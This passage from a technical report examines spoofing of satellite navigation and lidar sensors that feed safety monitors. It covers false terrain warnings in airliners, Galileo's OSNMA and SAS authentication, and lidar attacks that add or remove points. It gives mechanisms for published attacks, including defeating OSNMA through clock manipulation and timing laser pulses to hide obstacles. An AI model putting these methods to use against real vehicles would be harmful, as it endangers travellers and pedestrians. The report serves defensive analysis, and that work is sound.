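An error in *z* changes every computed clearance by the same amount. Suppose an aircraft is cruising at 11,000 m, higher than any mountain on Earth, when false signals put it at sea level. The computed clearance over any land above sea level is then negative, and the system issues a pull-up warning. An error in horizontal position makes the system read *T* in the wrong place, so it may warn of a mountain 200 km away.

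The same errors can also prevent a necessary warning. An aircraft at 3,000 m heading for a 2,950 m ridge has 50 m of clearance. If the required clearance is 200 m, the system should raise an alert. But if the satellite altitude is 500 m too high, the system computes a clearance of 550 m and gives no alert. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), published by the airline association IATA, lists both false and missing pull-up calls among the possible consequences of interference.

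CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from an association of air traffic control providers, describes a false ground proximity warning from April 2024. An aircraft cleared to land was turning towards the runway at 1,800 feet in good visibility when its crew reported the warning and broke off the approach. The published missed approach procedure there stops at 2,000 feet, but the crew selected 6,000 feet without clearance from the controller and climbed so fast that the aircraft overshot to 6,500 feet. No other aircraft was above it, and it later landed safely.

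An aircraft above it would have had less protection than usual. Airliners also carry a collision avoidance system, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and orders climbs or descents. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation regulator, notes that a pull-up alert takes priority over a traffic alert. OPSGROUP adds that the collision avoidance system withholds its orders while the crew is responding to a terrain warning. This ranking makes sense if the terrain warning is genuine, because terrain, unlike another aircraft, cannot move. But if the warning is false, a monitor with bad data overrides one that may be working properly. Berz (2026), in *GNSS Vulnerabilities and Emerging Threats*, a presentation from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, calls uncoordinated climbs after false terrain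 warnings the most severe threat from satellite interference.

Missing alerts are much less well documented, since a crew has no reason to report a warning it did not know it should have received. Even after a crash, the role of interference can be hard to establish. On 14 May 2026, a King Air air ambulance hit a mountain in New Mexico, killing all four people on board, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, the crew reported losing GPS about 15 minutes before the accident and later accepted a visual approach after reporting the town of Ruidoso in sight. The report gives no cause and does not mention a terrain warning. Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, writes that the investigators will identify a cause only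 in their final report, due next year. The Department of the Interior's safety bulletin *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) calls the jamming a possible contributor to the crew's loss of navigation.

### Faults that outlast the false signal

False alerts often begin after the aircraft has left the spoofed area. *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing* (Clausnitzer, 2024), a presentation from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the typical sequence after an abrupt takeover. The receiver finds the genuine signals again once the aircraft is out of the area, and everything seems to be back to normal. But some systems have not recovered, and the crew starts to receive warnings.

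OPSGROUP attributes these late alerts to the corrupted altitude in the terrain warning system. The receiver can also keep false values, such as a wrong date or a wrong table of satellite orbits, while its display looks normal. Pilots can stop the navigation computer from using GPS, but the receiver continues to supply the terrain warning system. Many pilots wrongly believe that this step switches off the receiver and protects the warnings.

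*GNSS RFI A Manufacturers' Perspective* (Murphy, 2026) reports data from monitoring software that Boeing installed on 886 long-haul airliners. On flights with symptoms of interference, 92 per cent of the aircraft recovered before landing. The other 8 per cent amounts to roughly 7,200 flights in eleven months. The recovery rate was 94 per cent after a loss of GPS, 88 per cent after a position error and 77 per cent after a date or time error, so the symptoms of spoofing lasted longer than those of jamming. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover.

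Berz presents an analysis of 397 transatlantic flights that were spoofed over the Black Sea. About 74 per cent broadcast good position quality after leaving the area, but about 10 per cent were still broadcasting the worst possible value when they reached the ocean. These figures describe satellite receivers and probably overstate how well the terrain warnings recovered, because the warning system can keep a false altitude after the receiver has returned to normal.

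A runtime monitor that stores past readings could have the same problem. The sensor error may return within its bound as soon as the spoofing stops, while the monitor still uses values it stored during the spoofing. Its designers would have to specify how it determines when to discard those values and how it discards them.

### How many flights meet interference

Published counts differ widely because they measure different events on different groups of aircraft.

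| Source | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPSGROUP | 15 July to 15 August 2024 | Analysis of the positions that aircraft broadcast | 41,000 spoofed flights |
| Murphy | 25 June 2024 to 27 May 2025 | Monitoring software on Boeing 777s, and on some 787s from April 2025 | Symptoms on 90,532 of 305,510 flights |
| IATA | 2025 (provisional) | Data recorded on the aircraft of participating airlines | 57.1 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights |
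| EASA | 30 days to 25 November 2026 | Position quality that aircraft broadcast, checked against reports | 49 airspace regions on the list of those mainly affected |

Boeing's monitoring software recorded symptoms of GPS interference on about 30 per cent of flights, while IATA's rate corresponds to less than 6 per cent. The Boeing figure covers long-haul aircraft types, many of which cross the Middle East or the Black Sea, and it includes position and time errors as well as losses of GPS. Most of the symptoms were losses. About 17,000 flights, or 19 per cent of those with symptoms, had a position error.

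The rate of GPS losses reported by IATA doubled from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and then hardly changed, although late reports may still raise the 2025 figure. IATA counts only GPS losses and is still developing a measure for spoofing. EASA concluded in July 2026 that interference had become more intense and more sophisticated. This could be true even with a flat rate of GPS losses if spoofing now makes up a larger share of interference.

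EASA's method can also miss spoofed aircraft. Each aircraft broadcasts a category from 0 to 11 for the quality of its position, and EASA computes the share of aircraft with a poor category. The category reflects the receiver's own bound on its position error. As the previous section showed, consistent false signals can leave this bound small, so a spoofed aircraft may broadcast a good category. EASA therefore also looks for pairs of positions that would require an impossible speed, which catches sudden jumps but can miss a slow drift.

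None of these counts records false terrain warnings. An anonymous air traffic control centre gave OPSGROUP a summary of its controllers' reports from January to July 2024. Of 2,021 reports of jamming or spoofing, the controllers classed 595 as spoofing. Spoofing led to 36 reported terrain warnings and 8 reported climbs without clearance. The centre counted only what controllers reported, so the true numbers were probably higher.

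### When crews stop believing the warning

Pilots learn to trust their instruments and follow standard procedures. Clausnitzer points out that when they get a false terrain warning, they can only ignore it or fly the mandatory escape manoeuvre. They cannot mute the spoken warning or turn it down. OPSGROUP received reports of warnings that continued from cruising altitude to landing.

Obeying a false warning can be risky. At cruising altitude, an aircraft has little spare speed, and some crews reported that their speed fell rapidly into the red band after they pulled up. A sudden climb can also injure passengers and cabin crew who are not strapped in. Nearer the ground, crews may pull up at heights such as 4,000 feet, where they rarely practise breaking off an approach.

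Many crews have become suspicious of the warnings. OPSGROUP found that false alerts had become routine on some routes and that pilots were reacting later. It fears that pilots will also take genuine warnings less seriously, including those from the basic functions, which spoofing cannot corrupt. About 70 per cent of the 1,997 crew members in its survey rated their concern about the effect on safety as very high or extreme. People who worry about spoofing were probably more likely to answer, but it is still plausible that frequent false alerts would weaken pilots' response to genuine ones.

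Spoofing makes it reasonable for crews to distrust terrain warnings, but that distrust is dangerous. Suppose that crews on a certain route receive a genuine warning once in 100,000 flights and that spoofing adds a false one once in 1,000 flights. Only about one warning in a hundred is then genuine. Obeying every warning is still better than ignoring them all if hitting a mountain is more than a hundred times worse than an unnecessary climb, and it is usually far worse than that. A crew can do better than either rule if it has other evidence, such as an altitude above every mountain in the region.

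Distrust also reduces the information that reaches regulators. One crew told OPSGROUP, "We see this all the time now, so we stop reporting". In monitoring data Berz presents for December 2025 to May 2026, pilot reports amounted to 2.6 to 8.1 per cent of detected jamming and spoofing events. Fatigue may not be the only reason, since EASA lets airlines leave jamming unreported if it had no effect on safety, though it still wants reports of all spoofing.

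### What the FAA and EASA advise, and what it costs

The FAA published a guide to interference with satellite navigation in December 2025 and a heavily revised version in March 2026. According to Ryan's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*, the new version advises pilots to watch for time shifts, disagreements between position sources and false terrain warnings, and to check their position and time against sources that do not use satellites. After a suspected encounter, pilots should tell air traffic control at once, prefer approaches that use ground-based radio beacons because the effects can last, and file a written report after landing. The RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) notes that the guide also covers human performance, including mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed responses to alerts.

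EASA's bulletin of July 2026 gives similar advice but assigns more of the responsibility to airlines and manufacturers. It recommends that airlines train crews for interference and assess what they lose when the terrain warning system fails. Before a flight into an affected area, airlines should check that backup equipment works and does not itself depend on satellites. If crews suspect spoofing, they should follow the manufacturer's instructions for their aircraft type. The recommendations are not mandatory. EASA does not currently regard the problem as an unsafe condition that would justify a binding directive, so the system remains certified despite the false alerts described in the bulletin. Murphy lists updates to make the terrain warnings more resilient among Boeing's unfinished work.

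Most of this advice takes time and attention, often during a busy approach. Under OPSGROUP's guidance for crews, pilots can also switch off the look-ahead functions before they enter a spoofed area, if the airline has an approved procedure. This prevents false alerts during the cruise and leaves the basic functions working, but it reduces protection. The loss is negligible over lowland at 11,000 m, but on a night descent among mountains it leaves the crew with only the few seconds of warning that a radio altimeter can give.

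Switching the look-ahead functions back on before the descent may not solve this, because the false altitude may still be in the system. The crew then has to choose between an approach with false alerts and one without look-ahead protection. OPSGROUP considers routine flight without look-ahead protection one of its greatest safety concerns.

### A pilot in place of the automatic switch

A terrain warning only instructs the pilot, whereas the monitor in a Simplex design switches control itself. The April 2024 crew acted much like an automatic switch, because its procedures required an immediate climb. Many other crews seem not to have climbed, since controllers at the anonymous control centre reported 36 warnings but only 8 uncoordinated climbs. The figures do not show how many of those crews had checked their position and how many had stopped believing the system.

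An automatic monitor would respond to the hundredth false alarm as promptly as the first. A pilot can check a warning by looking out of the window or asking a controller for the aircraft's position, but a monitor could make a similar check only if its designers had given it an equivalent source.

Like the emergency brake in Perception Simplex, the manoeuvre needs no satellite position. But a needless climb can endanger others, as a needless stop can on a busy road. A drone without an air traffic controller to clear the airspace would have less help than the crew had in 2024.

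These incidents are also milder than a deliberate attack on a monitor could be. OPSGROUP found no case of anyone targeting a civil aircraft, and it attributes nearly all the spoofing to states involved in regional conflicts. The false positions reached airliners as a side effect, so nobody had matched them to the terrain ahead, and many were absurd enough for a crew to recognise as false. An attacker who knew the route could instead shift the reported altitude by a few hundred metres near a ridge, and the pilot would get no warning.

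## Authentication of satellite navigation signals

A terrain warning system accepts a false altitude because an imitator can copy everything in the underlying signals from published documents. Cryptography can add something that an imitator cannot copy, and Galileo is the first satellite navigation system to use it for civilians. Since 24 July 2025, a free service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) has let receivers check whether a navigation message comes from Galileo. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), every truck and bus newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have a tachograph, the device that records driving times, that supports OSNMA. A runtime monitor needs more than a genuine message, because it acts on a position and may have to act within seconds.

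### Tags first, keys later

Galileo's signal has too little room for the obvious authentication design, in which the system signs every message with a private key and receivers check the signature with a public one. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) specifies 600 bits of OSNMA data per half-minute for each participating satellite, and one common type of digital signature takes 512 bits.

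Galileo therefore sends a much shorter tag of 40 bits, which it computes from the message and a secret key:

*tag* = the first 40 bits of *F*(*K*, *m*).

*K* is the key, and *m* contains the navigation data, the satellite's number and the time. *F* is a standard function whose output looks random to anyone without the key, so a forger has about one chance in a trillion of guessing a tag correctly. But a receiver needs *K* to check the tag, and anyone who has *K* can also make tags, so attackers could forge them if Galileo gave every receiver the key in advance.

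OSNMA uses a protocol called TESLA, which publishes each key only after it has become useless to a forger. If a satellite broadcasts its orbit data between 12:00:00 and 12:00:30, the tag follows in the next half-minute and the key in the half-minute after that. The receiver stores the data and the tag, waits for the key, uses it to compute its own tag from the data, and compares the two tags. If they match, the broadcast tag came from Galileo, because only Galileo knew the key before its publication.

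An attacker could still send false data, a false tag and a false key that all fit together, so the receiver has to check the key as well. Galileo generates its keys in advance as a chain. It starts with a random key *K_N* and computes each further key from the previous one with a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

*Kᵢ* = hash(*Kᵢ*₊₁).

The chain ends with the root key *K*₀, which Galileo signs. The satellites then broadcast the keys in reverse order, starting with *K*₁. To check a new key, a receiver hashes it and compares the result with a key it has already verified.

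A toy version of Galileo's key chain can use the last three digits of a number's square as the hash. Starting from 237, the chain continues with 169 (237² = 56,169), then 561 and 721. Galileo would sign 721 and later publish 561. A receiver squares 561 and gets 314,721, which ends in the signed 721, so the key is genuine. 169 is published next, and its square ends in 561, so that key is genuine too. Someone who knows only 721 would have to search for a number whose square ends in those digits. That takes at most a thousand tries here, but Galileo's keys are far too long for such a search.

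One signature authenticates the whole chain of keys, and a receiver that misses a few keys can repeatedly hash the next one it receives to check it against the last key it verified. All satellites share the chain. One satellite can broadcast tags for another's data, so receivers can authenticate data from satellites that do not transmit OSNMA.

### Two clocks that agree on the wrong time

Once a key is public, anyone can compute a valid tag for any data. A tag therefore authenticates data only if it reached the receiver before the key was published, which the receiver needs a clock to check. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) require the clock's uncertainty to be less than 15 seconds in either direction for ordinary tags. A receiver with an uncertainty of up to 165 seconds can still use slow tags, whose keys are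 published five minutes later than usual. A receiver with a worse clock must not use OSNMA.

Any quartz clock can stay within 15 seconds for a while, but something has to set it. The guidelines warn that the time a receiver computes from authenticated messages is not itself authenticated, so resetting the clock from the satellites is risky. The alternatives are a battery-powered clock that keeps running while the receiver is off, an external clock or a secure network connection.

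Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, point out that the check compares the signal with the receiver's clock, and so proves only that the two agree. If an attacker sets the clock back by two days and transmits signals dated two days ago, the check passes because both times are wrong by the same amount. The keys for that date are public by then, so the attacker can also write new messages with valid tags. The attack works without breaking the cryptography, by exploiting receivers that take their time from an unprotected source, such as an unauthenticated internet time server or a computer that can set the clock by command.

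The team tested the idea on two commercial and two software receivers, all of which support OSNMA. In every test in the table, the team altered the receiver's clock to match the signals, and the signals passed authentication.

| Signals | Receiver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, about 150 seconds old | Septentrio (commercial) | Time wrong by 150 s, although the receiver saw a difference of only 0.061 s between the two clocks |
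| Genuine, more than two days old | u-blox (commercial) | Time wrong by more than two days |
| Forged for four places and dates | u-blox (commercial) | Positions in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans, as the team had chosen |
| Forged on two frequencies for an hour | GNSS-SDR and OSNMAlib (software) | Average position about 0.6 m from the chosen point |

The results are convincing, but the team did not try every attack on every receiver. It reports forging positions on the u-blox receiver but only replaying recordings to the Septentrio receiver, and the two software receivers worked as a pair, one computing positions and the other checking tags. The forged signals worked reliably only up to 4 m from the laboratory transmitter, although a stronger transmitter would reach farther. The attacker must manipulate the receiver's clock as well as the signals reaching its antenna. When the team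 left the Septentrio receiver's clock alone, recordings more than 30 seconds old failed authentication, as they should.

Most of the repairs that Wang and colleagues propose concern the clock. A receiver should take its time from a trusted source, reject implausible jumps backwards, and switch OSNMA off if it cannot trust the source. Receivers that use internet time should adopt Network Time Security, a protocol that authenticates the server. Only authorised users should be able to set the clock by command, and the receiver should compare the new time with other sources. For a built-in clock, the number of days it can run without correction is roughly

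*N* ≈ *B*/*t*,

where *B* is the permitted error and *t* the drift per day. With 15 seconds permitted and half a second of drift a day, that is a month. A smaller *B* leaves less room for an attack but requires more frequent corrections or a better clock.

They also suggest that Galileo use different keys for different regions. At present, all satellites publish the same key at the same time, so one published key is enough to forge signals for any place on Earth. With regional keys, a forger could use each key only to forge signals for the region where it applied.

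A drone or car can avoid much of this trouble by setting its clock securely before it leaves and ignoring later commands to change it. Even a clock that drifts by one second a day is only about 0.02 seconds off after a half-hour flight.

### A genuine message with a false range

OSNMA lets a receiver with a good clock trust the orbits and clock corrections in the navigation message, and so the satellite positions *sᵢ* in the pseudorange equation. It does not protect the measured pseudoranges *ρᵢ*, which the receiver also needs. An attacker can therefore shift every range to fit a false position without changing the message.

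The European Union's service definition states this plainly in a table of Galileo's present and future authentication services, part of which reads as follows.

| Service | Data | Ranging | Real time | Receiver certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSNMA | yes | no | no | no |
| Signal Authentication Service | yes | yes | no | no |
| Public Regulated Service, for governments | yes | yes | yes | yes |

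The document also states that OSNMA "can only be used for non-safety critical purposes" unless certified or legally approved systems complement it. The Galileo programme does not currently intend to set up certification for receivers, and it leaves responsibility for the computed position to receiver manufacturers. A company that builds a monitor therefore cannot present OSNMA alone as the input assurance that NASA's recommendations require.

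The promised performance is also modest by safety standards. Over a year, tags for at least four satellites should reach any location within 30 seconds at least 95 per cent of the time. The service could meet that target and still miss the 30-second limit for an average of 72 minutes a day. A receiver that already holds recent keys should get its first authenticated position within 130 seconds in 95 per cent of cases. A receiver that starts with no keys may need up to six hours if it waits for the satellites to send the public key, but it can download the key instead.

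Relayed signals can pass authentication because the data, tag and key all arrive intact and in the right order. A relay 3 km away adds a delay of 10 microseconds, and the clock check tolerates an error more than a million times larger. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker can also receive the genuine message and put it on newly generated codes with different timing. The tags still match because the data is authentic, but the changed timing makes the receiver compute a false position.

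OSNMA makes such attacks somewhat harder because an attacker can't predict the bits of a tag and has to wait for each one or guess it. A receiver can look for signs of either. Galan-Figueras, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues (2026) note in *First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution* that this has limits, because only the very beginning of each transmitted symbol is unpredictable. The European Union's guidelines also recommend looking for unusual signal power and for traces of the genuine signals beneath the false ones. These checks can expose an attack, but they don't prove cryptographically that a range is right.

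### A ranging code that nobody can predict

To authenticate the range, Galileo has to transmit a code that an attacker cannot generate in advance. The Signal Authentication Service (SAS) does this on a separate signal, E6-C, by encrypting the code with a key that Galileo never publishes. Civilian receivers cannot generate the code either, so Galileo gives them pieces of it up to 16 milliseconds long, taken at intervals of 200 milliseconds. It encrypts each piece with an OSNMA key that the satellites have not yet broadcast, then puts it on a public server.

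The receiver downloads the pieces before it sets off. On the way, it records the raw radio signal for a few tens of milliseconds when a piece should arrive. When the satellites publish the OSNMA key, the receiver decrypts the piece and searches the recording for it. The position of a match gives the arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate a range that nobody could have forged by generating the code beforehand.

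Anderson (2025), in *Spoofing Missed-Detection Bounds for PRF GNSS Ranging Authentication Under AWGN Models*, calculates how strong this evidence is. The receiver multiplies each element of the recording by the corresponding element of the true code and averages the results. After scaling, a genuine signal scores 1 on average, while a guessed code scores 0 on average because half of its elements agree with the true code and half disagree. The receiver accepts scores above 0.5. Noise makes the scores vary, so the receiver has to average over enough code to distinguish a genuine signal from a guess. Even with a very weak signal, 342 milliseconds of code reduce the chance of accepting a guess to less than 2⁻¹²⁸. Galileo's pieces add up to that much in a little over four seconds.

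An attacker can also try to read the code off the air and retransmit it immediately. If the attacker reads each element correctly with probability *p*, the average score is 2*p* − 1, which reaches 0.5 when *p* is 0.75. The signal is so far below the noise that reading it takes a directional antenna, which authorities might be able to find. That possibility is somewhat reassuring near an airport, but much less so for a single drone in open country.

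Encryption does not stop relaying either. Anderson states that cryptography cannot protect against delays, and that a receiver can reject late signals only with a clock that does not depend on satellites. OSNMA tolerates an error of seconds in that clock, but detecting the 10-microsecond delay of a nearby relay requires accuracy to within microseconds. A quartz clock that drifts by a second a day loses that accuracy in less than one second. SAS still limits what a relay can do. An attacker can use public codes to separate the satellites' signals and delay each one differently. If the codes are encrypted, the attacker needs several antennas to separate the signals by direction. Otherwise, the attacker can only relay all the signals together, which makes the receiver report the position of the relay's antenna.

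### First results from orbit, and the American scheme

Galan-Figueras and colleagues computed the first time solution from an authenticated civil ranging signal. Only two satellites were transmitting the encrypted code regularly, with at most one in view at any moment, which is too few for a position. The team therefore used a fixed antenna near Leuven in Belgium whose position it knew. That left the receiver's clock error *b*, in metres, as the only unknown:

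*b* = *ρ* − *r* + *c*·*dt* − *I* − *T*.

Here *ρ* is the authenticated pseudorange, *r* the true distance to the satellite, and *dt* the satellite's clock error. *I* and *T* are the delays in the ionosphere and the lower atmosphere. The team determined the fixed delay inside the equipment from four earlier recordings and subtracted it. During a three-and-a-half-hour satellite pass on 9 September 2026, the root-mean-square error was 20 nanoseconds, or about 6 m of range, which is ordinary accuracy for one satellite on one frequency. The team assumed that nobody was relaying the signal, and took the orbits and the OSNMA keys from the internet.

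A week later, on 16 September, five satellites transmitted the encrypted code over Europe for two hours. Receivers at Andøya in Norway and at a laboratory in the Netherlands computed their positions from it, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026). EUSPA's *Galileo achieves first-ever civil authenticated GNSS position using Signal Authentication Service (SAS)* (2026) calls this the first civil position with both the data and the ranges authenticated.

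SAS is still in testing. *Beyond OSNMA* (Fernandez-Hernandez, 2026), a European Commission presentation, schedules encryption across the constellation for the second half of 2026 and the start of the initial service for early 2027. The plan exempts three of the oldest satellites, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025).

The United States has been developing a different scheme for GPS called Chimera. It replaces a small share of the code's elements with secret ones, which serve as a watermark, and also signs the navigation message. Ordinary receivers can ignore the watermark and keep tracking the signal, which they could not do without the key if the whole code were encrypted. Under a draft specification that the US Air Force Research Laboratory published in 2019, a receiver that relies on the satellites alone can check the watermark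 every three minutes. A receiver with a network connection can check it every 1.5 or 6 seconds because it gets the keys sooner.

In August 2025, the US launched NTS-3, an experimental navigation satellite built for about a year of tests, including some of Chimera. GPS does not yet offer Chimera as a service, and Wang and colleagues describe OSNMA as the only message authentication in operation on any satellite navigation system. Galileo may authenticate GPS messages before GPS does, since the European GNSS Service Centre says a future version of OSNMA will cover them.

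### How late the warning comes

The delay matters little for the message. A satellite's orbit data stays usable for much longer than a minute, so a receiver can keep using the last authenticated message until it has checked the new one. But a range describes where the vehicle is now, so the receiver has to use it at once and learns only later whether it was genuine.

For SAS, Galan-Figueras and colleagues give a minimum delay of 10 seconds and an interval of 30 seconds between keys. If spoofing begins just before the last piece of code that a key unlocks, the receiver can detect it after about 10 seconds. If it begins just after that piece, the receiver has to wait another 30 seconds for the next key, so detection takes about 40 seconds. The table below shows how far a vehicle travels in that time and in the three minutes that Chimera may need without a network.

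| Vehicle | In 10 s | In 40 s | In 3 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 60 km/h | 167 m | 667 m | 3 km |
| Drone at 15 m/s | 150 m | 600 m | 2.7 km |
| Airliner on approach at 70 m/s | 700 m | 2.8 km | 12.6 km |

The car in the first section needed 23 m to stop, so its monitor cannot wait for authentication before deciding to brake. A drone's monitor cannot wait either when the drone is near the edge of its permitted area. During a slow takeover that shifts the position by 1 m per second, the error can reach 40 m before the first warning.

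A late warning still limits how long an attack can go unnoticed. It also lets the monitor discard every value stored since the last successful check. The terrain warning systems that kept a false altitude long after the spoofing had no such check to show which values to discard. Designers could go further and treat every new position as provisional until it is authenticated. A car could use its wheel sensors to track its movement from the last authenticated position, and a 1 per cent error in these sensors would add about 7 m of position error over 667 m. The monitor would need a margin of that size, but an attacker could no longer choose the error freely.

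Better engineering can shorten the delay in authentication but cannot remove it as long as all receivers use the same public broadcast and none holds a secret. A lidar that marks its own pulses can check an echo immediately because it does not have to share the secret used to mark them.

Authentication cannot prevent jamming. A tag helps a receiver reject a false message, but it does not make a genuine one easier to receive, and a jammer drowns out the tags and keys along with the codes. Authentication would not have restored any positions for the aircraft that lost GPS over the North Sea on 9 November 2026. Designers therefore have to decide what the monitor does when authentication is unavailable. If it accepts unauthenticated positions whenever tags are missing, an attacker can jam the genuine signals and send false ones without tags. If it rejects them, a jammer can force a needless switch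 to the fallback, as with any other missing reading.

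## How lidar points are added and removed

A lidar times its own laser pulses, so it has an exact record of when each one left, which a satellite receiver lacks. Most lidars still cannot check that the light they receive is their own, so an attacker with a laser of the same wavelength can add points where there is nothing and remove the points on a real obstacle. The attacker usually needs a clear line of sight to the sensor and can't disrupt lidars across several countries from one ship.

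### Timing an echo

A lidar fires a short pulse and measures the time *t* until an echo comes back. The light travels to the obstacle and back at speed *c*, so the distance is

*d* = *ct*/2.

Each nanosecond of delay adds 15 cm to the measured distance. An obstacle 20 m away returns an echo after 133 ns. If the lidar instead accepts a pulse that arrives 100 ns later, it reports the obstacle at 35 m. The car in the first section's example needs about 23 m to stop from 60 km/h, so its monitor would not brake yet.

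The receiver is a light sensor behind a filter that blocks most colours other than the lidar's own. Its output shows how strong the light is and when it arrives, but not where it came from. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), which presents a lidar chip, starts from the problem that any light arriving during the measurement looks like an echo. The filter does not stop a laser of the lidar's own colour, and most lidars on cars use the same near-infrared colour.

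False pulses can easily be stronger than real echoes. A matt surface scatters light in all directions, so a 10 cm² lens catches less than a millionth of the light reflected by an obstacle 20 m away. A laser aimed straight at the lidar avoids this loss. When several pulses arrive during one measurement, many lidars keep only the strongest, so a stronger false pulse replaces the real echo. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues explain in *You Can't See Me* (2022) that manufacturers favour strong echoes because they expect them to come from nearby obstacles, which matter most.

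The attacker can change a point's distance but not its direction, because the lidar assigns each point to the direction in which it fired. However, the receiver also picks up light from the side, so one attacking device can affect beams across a wide angle.

### Adding points

Jonathan Petit and co-workers demonstrated the first attack in 2015 with a relay, which received the lidar's pulse and sent back a copy. If the relay is at distance *D* and adds a delay *τ*, the lidar reports a point at

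*D* + *cτ*/2.

The delay cannot be negative, so the phantom point is never closer than the attacker's relay. On a lidar that scans with narrow beams, the point also lies in the relay's direction, so a car driving toward it would reach the relay first.

In 2017, Hocheol Shin and co-workers removed this limit by predicting when the lidar would fire. Suppose the attacker's device is 30 m away and the false point should appear at 10 m. The false pulse must arrive 67 ns after the lidar fires, but light takes 100 ns to cross 30 m, so the device must send the pulse 33 ns before the lidar fires. This synchronised attack works only if the lidar's schedule is predictable, as it was on the Velodyne VLP-16, an older rotating model that most early studies used.

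Shin's group could place about 10 points. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) raised the number to about 60, and *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) raised it to 200. A car close ahead produces about 2,000 points, so these attacks relied on neural networks that mistook a small number of well-placed points for a car. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues placed more than 6,000 points in the VLP-16's output, enough to draw the complete shape of a car. An attacker with that much control does not need a weakness in the neural network, and the same false car would appear in the input to a geometric algorithm.

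### Removing points

Cao and colleagues removed obstacles from lidar data by sending strong pulses timed to look like echoes from very close to the sensor. A lidar normally keeps the strongest echo, so it records the false one instead of the real one. The sensor or its software routinely discards points closer than a minimum range, usually between 5 cm and 1 m, because they are unreliable. It therefore deletes the false echo too, leaving no points in that direction.

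Indoors, the team removed all points across a 45-degree angle. Outdoors, it hid a pedestrian who walked in front of a stationary car. It also used a camera to track the lidar on a car driving towards a traffic cone at about 5 km/h, and removed at least 90 per cent of the cone's points with a success rate of 92.7 per cent. In simulated drives at up to 32 km/h, the car could hit an obstacle that was hidden for only 40 per cent of the trip, because the obstacle reappeared too late for the car to stop.

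This method also depends on a predictable schedule, but flooding the lidar with pulses does not. In 2017, Shin's group tried to blind a lidar with continuous light and hid a metal plate about 40 cm wide for less than four seconds. Sato and colleagues replaced the continuous light with pulses that arrive more often than the lidar fires, so at least one falls within every measurement. If the pulses are a time *T* apart, the false distance can be anything between 0 and *cT*/2. The points on an obstacle scatter at random along their beams, so its shape disappears.

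### Older and newer lidars

Almost all earlier work had tested a single lidar model, so Sato and colleagues assembled nine, three older and six newer. Five of the newer lidars randomly vary the time between pulses, and the sixth varies the pulses themselves to recognise its own echoes, a technique called pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, not to stop attackers. The team published full measurements for seven models.

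| Lidar | Protection | False points added | Real points removed by flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 (older) | none | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c (older) | none | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | random timing | 28 | 28 |
| Robosense Helios | random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Livox Horizon | random timing | 19,182 | about 19,200 |
| Intel L515 | random timing | 321 | about 206,000 |
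| Hesai XT32 | pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 113 |

Random timing stopped synchronised attacks on every newer model that had it. The false points in those rows landed at random distances, so the attacker could not form the shape of a car or a wall. The Ouster's low figure is weak evidence about its design, because the sensor uses a less common wavelength for which the team could not buy a strong enough laser. The attacker could choose the shape freely only on the VLP-16. The VLP-32c fires two lasers at once, so its false points come in pairs at equal distances.

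To find out how much random timing helps, the team measured the variation on each lidar and applied the resulting errors to a false car in recorded scans. The standard deviation ranged from 1.5 m on the Helios to 110 m on another newer model. Five neural network designs detected the false car in 80 to 100 per cent of cases without these errors, but in an average of only 16 to 34 per cent with them. The training data mattered more than the design. One network trained on the nuScenes dataset still detected the false car every time, because it was sensitive enough to report a car from only 10 points. The same network trained on the data behind Baidu's Apollo detected it in 10 per cent of cases, but was easier to blind by removing points.

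Random timing gave much less protection against flooding. In a live test, an Apollo network failed to detect five real cars in front of a lidar for more than ten seconds. The team then simulated Apollo driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary car, with ten runs for each setting. When the attack began 18 m or more before the obstacle, every run with either Velodyne model or the Helios ended in a collision. When it began at 10 m, only one of the 40 runs across all the lidars tested with flooding ended in a collision, presumably because the car was already stopping. The lidar with pulse fingerprinting had no collisions at any distance.

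### Road tests at up to 60 km/h

All of these live tests took place within 10 m of the lidar, and the fastest target was Cao and colleagues' car at 5 km/h. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reported in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* that they had attacked a car at normal speed, using a device that automatically follows the lidar's own infrared light. There had been reason to doubt that anyone could do this, because at 100 m an aiming error of one degree misses by 1.7 m.

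A person drove a car along a private test road at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed. On its roof was a Livox Horizon, one of the newer lidars with random timing. The device stood 2 m from the lane and began to aim when the car was about 110 m away. A pedestrian stood a little closer to the car than the device, also 2 m outside the lane. The team flooded the lidar and checked whether the manufacturer's detection software reported the pedestrian.

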